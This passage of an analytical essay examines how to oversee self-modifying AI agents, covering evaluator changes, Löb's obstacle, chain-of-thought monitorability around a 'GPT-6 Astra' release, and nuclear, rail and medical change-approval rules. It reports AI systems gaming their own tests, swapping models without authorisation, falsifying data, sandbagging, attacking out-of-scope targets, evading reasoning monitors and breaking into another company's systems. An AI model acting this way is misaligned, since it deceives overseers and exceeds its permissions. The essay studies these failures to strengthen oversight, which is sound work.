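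Even an exact rollback does not undo what the agent did while the modification was in use. When Wang and Qi put three approved changes into use one at a time, each altered the outcome of 24% to 28% of tasks, on average 17 percentage points more than the 8% that differed between two runs of the unchanged agent. Across the three changes, 18 tasks went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure. The average success rate therefore barely moved, and an overseer who watched only that rate would have had little reason to roll back any of the changes.

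*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes some losses as irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state or because the available remedies are inadequate. The company could delete the compressed memory in a second, but it couldn't make customers' leaked data secret again. Faulty repairs would also stay in the code until someone found them. Suppose these repairs did half as much damage in the second quarter as the faulty memory would have done. Detection would then save 92 units instead of 192, and the trial would need a detection rate of about 87% instead of 42%. If more than 56% of the damage continued, no detection rate would be high enough.

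The company can reduce this remaining damage by recording which repairs the agent made with the new memory, so that engineers can check or reverse them after a rollback. It should also have the agent keep updating the plain-text notes during the trial, because otherwise the restored notes will be three months out of date.

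## Changes that affect oversight itself

Tests, trials and rollback all depend on someone noticing when a change has done harm, and some changes weaken that ability. An agent may propose a new evaluator, which would determine what counts as a good change in later reviews. Another change may make it harder for reviewers to see what the agent is doing. Both kinds of change also affect later approvals.

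### Why a new evaluator's own verdicts are not enough

Suppose the company scores repairs with a judge model, and the agent proposes a new judge. The old judge passes 60% of a set of repairs, and the new one passes 70% of the same set. The new judge may be passing good repairs that the old one wrongly failed, or it may be missing faults that the old one caught. The pass rate alone doesn't show which, since a judge that passed every repair would score 100%.

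The old judge's verdicts are a poor standard for the new judge too. If the new judge catches a security fault that the old one misses, they will disagree because the new one is better. A company that required the new judge to agree with the old one would reject that improvement.

When an evaluation criterion changes, some criterion has to authorise the change, a problem Koch calls the evaluative lock. If the old criterion authorised it, the change is valid only by the old standard. If another criterion did, someone has to state that criterion and explain how it relates to the old one. Trying the new criterion on an isolated copy doesn't remove the problem, because judging the trial also requires a criterion. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system revising its own evaluation criterion, since designers or a fixed higher criterion generally control such revisions. This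 helps overseers, because they can choose the standard that judges the evaluator.

Pu and colleagues describe a study by Guo and colleagues of agents that write their own tests. These tests could keep giving favourable results while the agents' performance on protected tests got worse. Using outside tests to accept or reject changes reduced the damage.

Statistical Gödel Machines avoid the problem by keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach, in what Wu and colleagues call a protected verification layer. A certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a change to this layer. For that, they require both a separate argument that the new evaluator is valid and consistent accounting of the risk already taken.

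Under the schedule described earlier, the first test uses a level of 0.025 out of a total budget of 0.05. If every new evaluator restarted the count, the levels of forty first tests would add up to 1, and the guarantee would be meaningless.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same cases

Pu and colleagues propose a direct test of a new evaluator:

1. Freeze a set of candidates, so that neither evaluator can influence them.
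2. Have the old and new evaluators score every candidate.
3. Find the decisions that differ, and check them against a protected reference that the improvement process cannot affect.

For the repair agent, the reference could be a line-by-line reading by senior engineers, or a record of which repairs caused trouble over the following months. Suppose the reference shows that 120 of 200 frozen repairs are sound and 80 are faulty:

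| Judge | Sound repairs passed | Faulty repairs passed | Pass rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 110 of 120 | 10 of 80 | 60% | 90% |
| New | 116 of 120 | 24 of 80 | 70% | 86% |

If the new judge passes everything that the old one passed, their verdicts differ on 20 repairs. The new judge is right on 6 of them and the old judge on 14. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the company might want more cases before it rejects the new judge permanently. But it has no reason to adopt the new judge yet, even though the 10-point rise in the pass rate would have suggested that it should.

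The reference has to stay independent, because if the agent tuned the new judge on the engineers' verdicts, the judge could match them on these 200 repairs and do badly on others. Pu and colleagues therefore recommend recording each evaluator's data, prompts and code, and who is authorised to change them. They cite PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train models. Researchers observed contaminated data and unauthorised swaps of one saved model for another.

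Frozen candidates also can't show what the agent will propose once it starts seeking the new judge's approval. For changes to the improvement procedure as a whole, Pu and colleagues suggest running two copies of the system from the same starting point, one with the old procedure and one with the new. Both copies get the same tasks and equal budgets, and their results are then compared on protected tests. In a review that Pu and colleagues cite, only four of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved an improvement procedure compared the earlier and later versions on equal terms.

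### The Löbian obstacle

A proof that the new evaluator is reliable would not depend on the evaluator's own verdicts, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) show in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* why this approach fails in the most natural case.

A reasoner might act only after proving, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. It could build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T, but finds proofs much faster. If the reasoner could check every future action of the successor, it wouldn't need one, so it has to approve the successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

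The difficulty arises in four steps:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the reasoner must therefore prove, using T, that any action that T proves safe really is safe.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic. It shows that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can already prove S.
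4. The reasoner can therefore trust the successor about a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. If it could prove the general claim in step 2, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The theorem is less surprising when S is the statement "0 = 1". Since S is false, "if T proves S, then S is true" amounts to the claim that T never proves S, which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

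The obstacle applies when the reasoner must approve the successor in advance. If the successor submits a proof before each action, the reasoner can check it and so have its own proof that the action is safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a fixed checker can supervise a far more capable searcher. But the checker has to stay in place, like the protected layer of a statistical gate. A Gödel machine that considers replacing its own proof checker can't rely on that checker staying fixed.

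### Partial answers from tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent "tiling" if it will approve successors much like itself, so that the pattern can repeat like floor tiles. The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor's. Let T be a proof system, and let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can only approve one that uses a still weaker system, so the chain of approvals eventually ends. A parent that starts ten levels up can support ten generations.

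Looser forms of self-trust can lead to the opposite failure. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe a procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Each version of the agent concludes that the next will make sure the button gets pressed, and leaves the job to it. Because every version reasons this way, none ever presses the button.

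In another approach, parametric polymorphism, the agent reasons about an unspecified number of remaining steps, κ, and each successor has to guarantee one step fewer than its parent. Because κ has no fixed value, every generation can use the same proof system, whereas with a fixed number of levels the system would weaken. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard such methods as only a partial solution and leave open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has probabilities instead of proofs.

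Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) made progress on probabilistic self-trust in *Logical Induction*, which describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Roughly, if the procedure learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80%, it gives the statement about that much now. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the procedure never treats its later beliefs as certain to be true. But the result holds only in the long run, the procedure is far too slow to use, and the result concerns trust in later beliefs, not the decision to build a successor.

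Fallenstein and Soares think real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for a company that judges a new evaluator by its record on frozen cases, but the company still needs a source of trust outside the evaluator. That source is the protected reference, which serves the same purpose as the stronger assumption in the logical work.

### Readable reasoning

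An overseer can also lose track of what a system is doing, even if the evaluator hasn't changed. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well such a monitor can work out what the model is doing.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. Models need to write out some of their steps to solve hard problems, and they often do so even when they don't need to. Both could change with new training methods or designs, so they call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment. For example,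 if later training makes the reasoning less readable, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

This compensatory rule allows a loss of oversight if other gains outweigh it, whereas lexical priority for oversight would forbid any such loss. A developer who uses the compensatory rule has to count the whole loss, including the effect on later changes. If a change makes an agent less readable in general, it also lowers the detection rate for every later change, which makes trials of those changes less valuable.

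### How monitorability has changed

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In the evaluations, a model performs a task, and a monitor model answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which steps its solution used, or whether it cheated on a programming task. A grader then compares the monitor's answer with the known truth. The main score combines the share of true cases that the monitor catches with the share of false cases that it clears, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit.

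OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these evaluations to Astra, released in September 2026, and to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether they read only the chain of thought or also saw actions. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence the monitor needed. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra wrote at length, but it stayed lower in two tests, in which Astra gave an independent-sounding reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

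Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers were clearer. In one test, however, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

The card also reports measurements of how well the models can control or do without written reasoning, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI):

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
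|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about the form of its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a reader of the reasoning caught, when testers told the model to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

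The still earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% on the first measure. OpenAI had welcomed this weakness in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either.

These figures measure how well a model can control its reasoning, which doesn't show that it uses this ability to deceive. Inc. Russia, summarising OpenAI research, reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors. UK AISI says that it did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and that its maths figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

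### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same kind of choice with Astra, a new model that was more capable and harder to monitor. Astra is not a self-modification in the sense used here, because OpenAI decided how to build it. The company released Astra on 3 September 2026 and disclosed the loss of monitorability the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this loss among the most important facts about the launch.

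OpenAI responded by extending automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. A similar system already covered use inside the company, where it can alert staff who can stop a job. OpenAI also said it had no plans to offer a version of Astra that skips written reasoning. It is studying how to reverse the change and how to monitor a model's internal activity directly. It promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

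OpenAI's main reason for going ahead was that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI regards a model's own alignment as the main protection against harm, with monitoring as an extra layer. It also notes that most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. Astra showed no ability to conceal long reasoning inside ordinary text, so a harmful task that requires long reasoning should still leave traces. When a sensitive monitor had access to both reasoning and actions, it caught almost all of the sabotage that researchers asked for.

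The weakest part of this case is that the evidence of good behaviour depends partly on the visibility into Astra's reasoning that OpenAI lost. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, less readable reasoning makes that harder to discover.

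Readable reasoning can still help overseers tell whether a model misunderstood its instructions, as tests by UK AISI show. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. In the runs that UK AISI examined most closely, Astra always considered the limits of the assignment in its written reasoning, though it often went on to violate them. An action log alone would not have distinguished this from a misunderstanding. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how it would have acted with real targets.

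Readable reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

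Other critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy Astra's design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That claim does not rule out other effects on monitorability, and Inc. Russia summarises research that identifies design as one cause of less readable reasoning.

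OpenAI's leaders share some of these concerns. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). He said the day Astra launched that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026).

OpenAI gave no number for the limit it promised, so outsiders can't tell whether a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has crossed it. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says Astra is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Thezvi objects that the company seems to have no plan to fix this, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts for now. A company that wants such a limit to constrain its decisions should set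 it before measuring the candidate, as is done with thresholds in statistical gates.

### Extending the check first

The overseer can also postpone the decision and try to find a way to check the unchecked dimension. For the compressed memory, the company might build a tool that translates the numbers into text, or ask an AI assistant to look for faults. Lu distinguishes between searching better and widening what a check can cover.

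In Lu's experiment, an agent repairs small programs with eight inputs, and an exact checker tests each attempt on every possible input. The checker can also return an example on which the attempt fails. With these examples, the agent needed about 10 checks on average to find a correct program, compared with 1,094 when it tried programs in order. The examples did not change which problems it could solve. When Lu allowed the agent to change more parts of the program, the number of problems it could solve rose from 81 to 2,187.

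Lu proves that if a new arrangement can accept a task that the old one never could, then the checker now receives records that the old rules excluded, accepts something based on records that would not have satisfied it before, or both. Both arrangements must also be sound for the same task, because otherwise a checker that had only become more lenient would appear to cover more.

By the same reasoning, an assistant that reads test logs faster than people do will find more faults, but only those that show up in the logs. To check for other faults, the company needs new evidence, such as a record of which parts of the memory influenced each repair, or a new way to interpret the evidence it already has.

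Random audits can help when explaining every change in full would take too much work. Suppose a full explanation takes 100 times as much work as the change itself. Requiring one for a random 1 in 10,000 changes adds only 1% to the average work per change. This can discourage an agent from proposing changes it couldn't defend, if it expects an audit and cares about the result. It does little about faults the agent doesn't know about, because 9,999 in 10,000 changes still go unexamined.

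### What would show that a dimension has become checkable

If 97% of compressed memories are sound, an assistant asked to check them will be right 97% of the time if it always reports that they are sound. It will also nearly always agree with reviewers who assume the memories are sound. Agreement on cases the reviewers can judge is weak evidence anyway, because they need help with the cases they can't judge.

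The company should instead measure how often the assistant catches memories that are known to be faulty. Engineers could build some with deliberate faults and mix them with sound ones without telling the assistant which is which. Let d be the share of faulty memories that the assistant catches, and suppose that it never flags a sound one. If the chance of a fault was p beforehand, then after a clean report it is

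p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

If p is 10%, the reviewers' upper estimate, this falls below the break-even probability of 4% when d is above 62.5%. The assistant could show that d is this high by catching seven out of seven planted faults, because an assistant that catches only 62.5% of faults would catch all seven less than 4% of the time. The reviewers could then approve the memory even under maximin.

That test takes little work for such a large effect, but it is only as good as the planted faults. If all seven are crude and of one kind, the test doesn't show whether the assistant can catch subtle faults of another kind. Better faults would come from engineers who don't know how the assistant works, or from memories that had seemed sound but proved faulty months later. The company should also measure how often the assistant flags sound memories, since an assistant that flags everything catches every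 fault. Wang and Qi's deletion test applies too. If the assistant gives the same report after someone removes security from its instructions, it was not checking security.

Asking the assistant repeatedly does not replace this evidence, because calls to the same model share its errors. Lu stresses that a learned judge's agreement with itself is no reason to trust it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much the answer can vary between dimensions. The researchers knew which runs contained misbehaviour, so they could count what the monitors missed. In a test where they told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost no deliberate underperformance on a multiple-choice test and less than half of it on programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not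 catch hidden underperformance reliably. An overseer could therefore treat attacks like those in the test as close to checked, but deliberate underperformance as unchecked.

The evidence can also go out of date. The monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's hidden wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's, although the monitor's task had not changed. If a proposed change could affect how readable the agent is, the company needs to repeat the planted-fault test on the candidate before relying on that check to approve it.

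## Change approval in nuclear power, railways, medical devices and AI companies

Nuclear plants, railways and medical devices also change while in use, and nobody can measure every effect of those changes in advance. Their regulators have written rules for deciding which changes to approve. These rules give predicted benefit a smaller role than the expected-value rule does, and they generally require whoever wants a change to supply the evidence.

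### Which changes a nuclear plant may approve itself

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not review every change to a nuclear plant. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which ones it must see first. Under the current text in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, the operator compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report. This report describes the plant and the accidents that its designers have analysed. The operator needs the NRC's approval if the change would do any of the following:

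- Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an analysed accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either.
- Create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result.
- Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material.
- Depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis relies on.

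None of these criteria mentions benefit. If a new pump would halve the frequency of one accident but could also cause a type that nobody has analysed, the operator can't weigh the two effects and go ahead. The rule takes the decision away from the operator without forbidding the pump, much as a gate can refer a change to a human without rejecting it.

The criterion about new types of accident doesn't depend on how likely the accident is. This makes it suitable for aspects of a modification that haven't been checked, because reviewers can often see that a new kind of failure is possible long before they can estimate its probability.

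The compressed memory might pass that criterion. Plain-text notes could also store the lesson that repairs pass sooner without a security check, so the type of failure isn't new. But the memory would not pass the last criterion. The company now shows that the agent's notes are sound by reading them, which wouldn't work with the new memory. A nuclear plant operator can change part of an evaluation method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose.

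An operator that decides a change doesn't need approval must write down why. It must keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The NRC can therefore find a pattern of poor judgements later, even though it didn't see the individual decisions at the time.

The NRC has proposed loosening this rule in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal at most. They could also change some evaluation methods without review if they had an acceptable programme for validating their models. TRTR's *Risk-Informing 10 CFR 50.59 and Allowing Flexibility for Changes to Methods*, a notice from an organisation of research reactors, specifies that calculated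 risk would apply to the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. It mentions no change to the criteria on new kinds of failure.

The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC called a different rule, about reusing test data, its first major change to reactor regulations since an executive order to speed up licensing.

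### Why a small calculated risk is not enough

For changes that do need approval, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an operator can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment. This is a model that lists the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how often each would happen. Operators may use other methods, but the NRC expects a change under this one to meet five requirements:

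1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth has numerical limits. They apply to two quantities: how often the reactor's core would suffer damage, and how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could take shelter or leave. Per million reactor-years, the limits are:

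| Quantity | Very small increase | Larger increase, considered only if the plant's total is low | Not normally considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | Below 1 | 1 to 10, with a total below 100 | Above 10 |
| Large early release | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 1, with a total below 10 | Above 1 |

Suppose a plant has two backup diesel generators with separate fuel tanks, and the operator wants to replace the tanks with a single shared one. The plant's core damage frequency is 40 per million reactor-years, and the risk model predicts an increase of 3. The new total of 43 would be below 100, so the NRC could consider the change. The model also predicts an increase of 0.05 in large early releases, which counts as very small, so the change meets both limits.

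However, water in the shared tank could now stop both generators at once. The risk model includes this possibility and gives it a low probability, but the operator must separately consider whether the change introduces a new common cause of failure without a defence against it, and this change does. The low calculated risk can't excuse this, because the NRC expects the change to meet all the requirements and says of the separate analyses that "None of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself."

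The operator could improve the proposal by giving each generator its own small reserve tank, since the NRC accepts that a new defence can make up for the loss of another. The agency is more reluctant to accept procedures in place of equipment. If the operator proposed daily fuel tests instead of reserve tanks, it would have to show that it wasn't relying too heavily on the tests.

The guide therefore mixes veto and compensatory rules. One layer of defence can partly compensate for another, but a low calculated risk can't compensate for inadequate defence overall. The NRC's reason for keeping calculated risk and defence in depth separate is that defence in depth also protects against failures nobody foresaw. A risk model includes a failure such as water in a fuel tank only if somebody thought of it.

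An operator who proposes an increase in risk should also describe the benefits, which should be commensurate with the increase. If the figures are close to the limits, the operator should address whether it could make the change with a smaller increase. A large benefit may be necessary for approval but isn't enough on its own.

The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk and still protected the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because of uncertainty and because new safety issues continue to emerge even in a mature industry. A related federal rule, reproduced on the site CustomsMobile, is similarly strict. It allows a change without prior approval only if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal decrease in defence in depth.

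The NRC calls its numerical limits approximate. When it reviews a change that slightly exceeds one, the operator may argue that the change has safety benefits the model leaves out, but must also make sure that the model hasn't left out any harms. An operator with permission to approve its own changes must apply the limits exactly. An AI company could similarly set fixed limits for an automatic gate and give an independent reviewer some discretion.

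### When the risk model is incomplete

The NRC compares its limits with the mean of the estimated risk, which averages over every value the risk might have. This can differ from a best guess. Suppose the reviewers of the compressed memory give a weight of 50% to a fault probability of 3%, and 25% each to 1% and 10%. The mean is then

0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% + 0.25 × 10% = 4.25%

This is above the break-even probability of 4%, so under the expected-value rule the reviewers would reject a change that they would have approved at their best guess of 3%.

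The operator must then show that other reasonable assumptions wouldn't change the conclusion. An assumption counts as reasonable if experts broadly accept it and it has at least as sound a technical basis as the one in the model. This rule resembles maximin, but it gives some protection against reviewers who imagine ever worse cases. It works less well when experts have no broadly accepted assumptions, for example about what a compressed memory contains.

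Some risks are missing from the model altogether. The NRC calls this completeness uncertainty and says that its size is difficult or impossible to determine. One example is how a plant's organisation affects its safety, which no current method can include explicitly. These risks belong to u, the unchecked part of a change's value. The NRC accepts several responses:

- The operator can extend the analysis to cover the missing risks.
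- It can apply stricter limits to the risks that it has analysed.
- It can give reasons why the missing risks are too small to matter.
- It can redesign the change so that it doesn't affect the parts of the plant that the model leaves out.
- It can limit where or how quickly it makes the change.

The fourth response would be the most useful for a coding agent, because nobody has to estimate the missing risk. For instance, if nobody can assess how a new tool affects customers' databases, the company could approve the tool only for jobs with no database access, provided it can enforce that restriction. The second response is hard to justify unless the analysed risks are linked to the missing ones. For example, a stricter test of whether the agent's repairs succeed wouldn't limit how many passwords it leaks.

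Under another NRC default, the operator generally treats a component as important to safety unless there is compelling evidence that it matters little. A company could similarly treat any memory entry it can't read as relevant to security and require the corresponding security checks.

If an operator made 20 changes that each raised core damage frequency by 0.9 per million reactor-years, each increase would count as very small, but the total would be 18 per million reactor-years, which the NRC would not normally consider in a single change. The NRC therefore expects the decision process to track the cumulative effect of changes, which also protects against bio-creep.

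An operator can combine related changes into one request, so that a reduction in one risk offsets an increase in another. The NRC says that operators should not accept a higher risk from likely events, such as a broken steam generator tube, in exchange for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as an earthquake. The combined changes also should not create significant new accident sequences. This second condition would have helped with the self-modifying agents described earlier, where rules that had each passed a gate seemed to do harm together.

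Monitoring after approval has to measure something that represents the risk and detect a problem long before the public is in danger. For the compressed memory, the company could not rely on the repair success rate, because the fault in question could raise it. It would have to track something else, such as how often the agent skips a security check. When uncertainty is high, the NRC expects operators to introduce a change in stages.

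### Railways: deciding whether a change is significant

The European Union regulates railway changes through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). If a change affects safety, the organisation proposing it uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. The regulation lists six criteria, which would apply to the compressed memory as follows:

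| Criterion | What the organisation considers | Compressed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system | A loss of 200 units a quarter, or 50 with an outside program that runs the security checks |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to the organisation | New to the company |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | Reviewers can't trace how an entry affects a repair |
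| Monitoring | Whether it can monitor the change throughout its life and intervene | It can watch the repairs but can't read the memory |
| Reversibility | Whether it can return to the previous system | Yes, if it keeps the old notes up to date |
| Additionality | The combined effect with recent changes that it judged not significant | Depends on the agent's other recent changes |

A reviewer could hardly call this change insignificant. It does well only on reversibility, which covers returning to the old system but not recovering leaked data. The criteria are still useful because reviewers can apply most of them without knowing the probability of a fault.

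If a change isn't significant, the organisation applies its own safety method. If the change is significant, the organisation must identify the hazards and show that it controls each one, and an independent body assesses its work. In some cases a national safety authority must also give permission. To show that a risk is acceptable, the organisation can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimate the risk explicitly.

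No code of practice covers the compressed memory. The old notes have a track record, but they are a poor comparison because they store information differently and people can read them. That leaves an explicit estimate of 1% to 10%, which the reviewers already had. The regulation requires a stricter process for the change but doesn't supply the evidence that the process needs.

The European Commission amended the regulation in 2015 to set common targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, for instance, the organisation doesn't have to reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. Testing alone can't show this, as Butler and Finelli calculated for aircraft software, so the evidence has to come largely from how engineers design and check the system.

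The significance test has two weaknesses. The regulation doesn't say how to weigh the six criteria against each other, so two experts could disagree about the same change. The organisation that wants the change is also the first to judge whether it is significant. It must document its reasons, but if it wrongly decides that the change is insignificant, the independent assessment never happens. An AI agent should therefore not apply these criteria to its own proposals.

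### Medical devices: approving a class of changes in advance

Full review of every change would be slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. In the United States, a maker normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve some future changes together with the device, under a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

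1. A description of the specific changes that the maker plans.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that each change must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and in combination.

For example, the maker of a program that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. The maker could release a retrained version without asking the FDA again, but only if it met these standards. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, could need a new submission.

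The FDA therefore judges the test before the maker has any results, as the overseer does in a Statistical Gödel Machine. The guidance also asks makers to compare changed versions with the original device, which helps expose bio-creep.

This approach would suit an agent that often proposes small edits to its instructions. The company could give a single approval for a class of edits, such as changes to how the agent formats its reports, and specify the tests each edit must pass. An edit that mentioned passwords, security checks or network access would fall outside the class. Reviewers would then spend their time on unusual proposals.

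The compressed memory would not qualify, because the company can't write an acceptance test for an effect it doesn't know how to measure. The plan excludes changes that lack such evidence, so it works like a veto on ignorance for whole classes of changes. It also requires the maker to know in advance roughly what it will want to change. A self-modifying agent may be useful because it proposes changes that nobody planned, and a change control plan doesn't speed up their approval.

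### ALARP: a ceiling, and a cost-benefit test below it

British safety law often requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a safety measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would let the employer leave it out whenever its cost exceeded its benefit.

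In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested that a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is intolerable in almost all circumstances, whatever the benefit. Below about 1 in a million a year, the regulator generally doesn't ask for further safeguards. Between these levels, the employer has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

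The outside security program described earlier would cut the possible loss from 200 to 50 units a quarter and the gain from 8 to 6. If a fault has probability p, the program saves 150p units on average and costs 2:

| Chance of a fault | Average saving | Cost | Cost divided by saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3% | 4.5 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 15 | 2 | 0.13 |

At 1%, the program costs 1.33 times what it saves, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. But that ratio is hardly gross disproportion. If the company requires any safeguard that costs up to twice what it saves, it must add the program at every probability in the range. The reviewers can therefore decide whether to add the program without agreeing on p, even though they can't decide whether to approve the memory.

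A company could go further than the usual practice and treat refusal as a safeguard too. Refusing a change gives up a gain b and avoids an average loss of pL. With a disproportion factor of k, the company would approve only if

b > k × p × L

If k is 2 and there is no outside program, the memory passes only if p is below 2%, so the reviewers would refuse it at their best guess of 3%. With the program, the limit rises to 6/(2 × 50), or 6%, so the memory would pass at the best guess but not at the upper end of the range. This rule also rejects changes that meet a probability cap but aren't worthwhile.

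The choice of k is partly arbitrary because British law sets no single figure. Applying the ceiling also requires a probability, so ALARP doesn't entirely solve the problem of missing evidence. Its main advantage is that the company must compare safeguards before it compares the benefit with the risk, so a large benefit can't justify leaving out a cheap safeguard.

### AI developers' own frameworks

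Under their policies for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly assess how capable a model has become. This differs from the change rules above. Under 10 CFR 50.59, for example, a nuclear plant's operator assesses how a particular change affects a system that has already been analysed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. At the Critical level for self-improvement, where a model could fully automate AI research, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

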